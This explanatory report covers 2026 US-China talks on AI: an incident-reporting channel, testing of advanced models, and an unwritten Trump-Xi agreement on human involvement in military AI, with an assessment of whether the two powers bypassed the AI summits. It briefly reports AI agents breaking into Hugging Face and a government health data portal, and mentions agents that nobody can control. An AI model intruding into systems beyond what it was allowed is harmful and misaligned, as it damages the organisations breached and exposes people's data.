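Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

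During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

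The announcement left unclear when the channel would start, what kinds of incident it would cover, and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for seriousness.

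Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, leads for the United States. On 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain had excluded China from its discussion of that subject three years earlier. Bessent also stressed that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

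Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

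That agreement warrants some caution because it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had put a narrower promise in writing, that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

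The dialogue's next meeting was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site udn. It is not clear whether it took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

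### Did the two powers bypass the summits?

One interpretation is that the two largest AI powers now deal with urgent matters between themselves and leave the summits to everyone else. The September talks took place within trade negotiations led by Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and no other country had a seat. Trump's opposition to international rules on AI also supports this interpretation. The timing suggests that recent security incidents prompted the talks more directly than any summit did, and neither government needed a summit declaration to see that such incidents could cause an international crisis. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

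But the two countries have not settled anything beyond agreeing to talk and to set up a channel, whose rules they have yet to write. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. There was no major breakthrough in Shenzhen either, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

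The other interpretation is that years of multilateral contact made the channel possible. The strongest evidence is that its subjects closely match the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries endorsed. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has mentioned agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that could reach non-state actors. The summits may have helped officials on both sides get used to treating these as shared problems. However, almost any expert would have produced the same list after the summer's incidents.

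The dates also fit, though only loosely. Two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva a week before the Seoul summit. But those talks were bilateral and separate from the summits, and they are a more obvious model for the new dialogue than any summit. Neither of the official texts that ChinaTechNews.com quotes credits the summits. The American government has also changed since 2024, so few of the people who attended the early meetings can have been involved in the latest negotiations.

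The evidence therefore favours the view that the two powers bypassed the summits, and that earlier bilateral talks were the most likely preparation for their channel. This assessment could change if the channel comes to rely on institutions that the summits helped create. Triolo suggested that the channel's technical staff could work from existing safety institutes. The obvious American candidate would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute.
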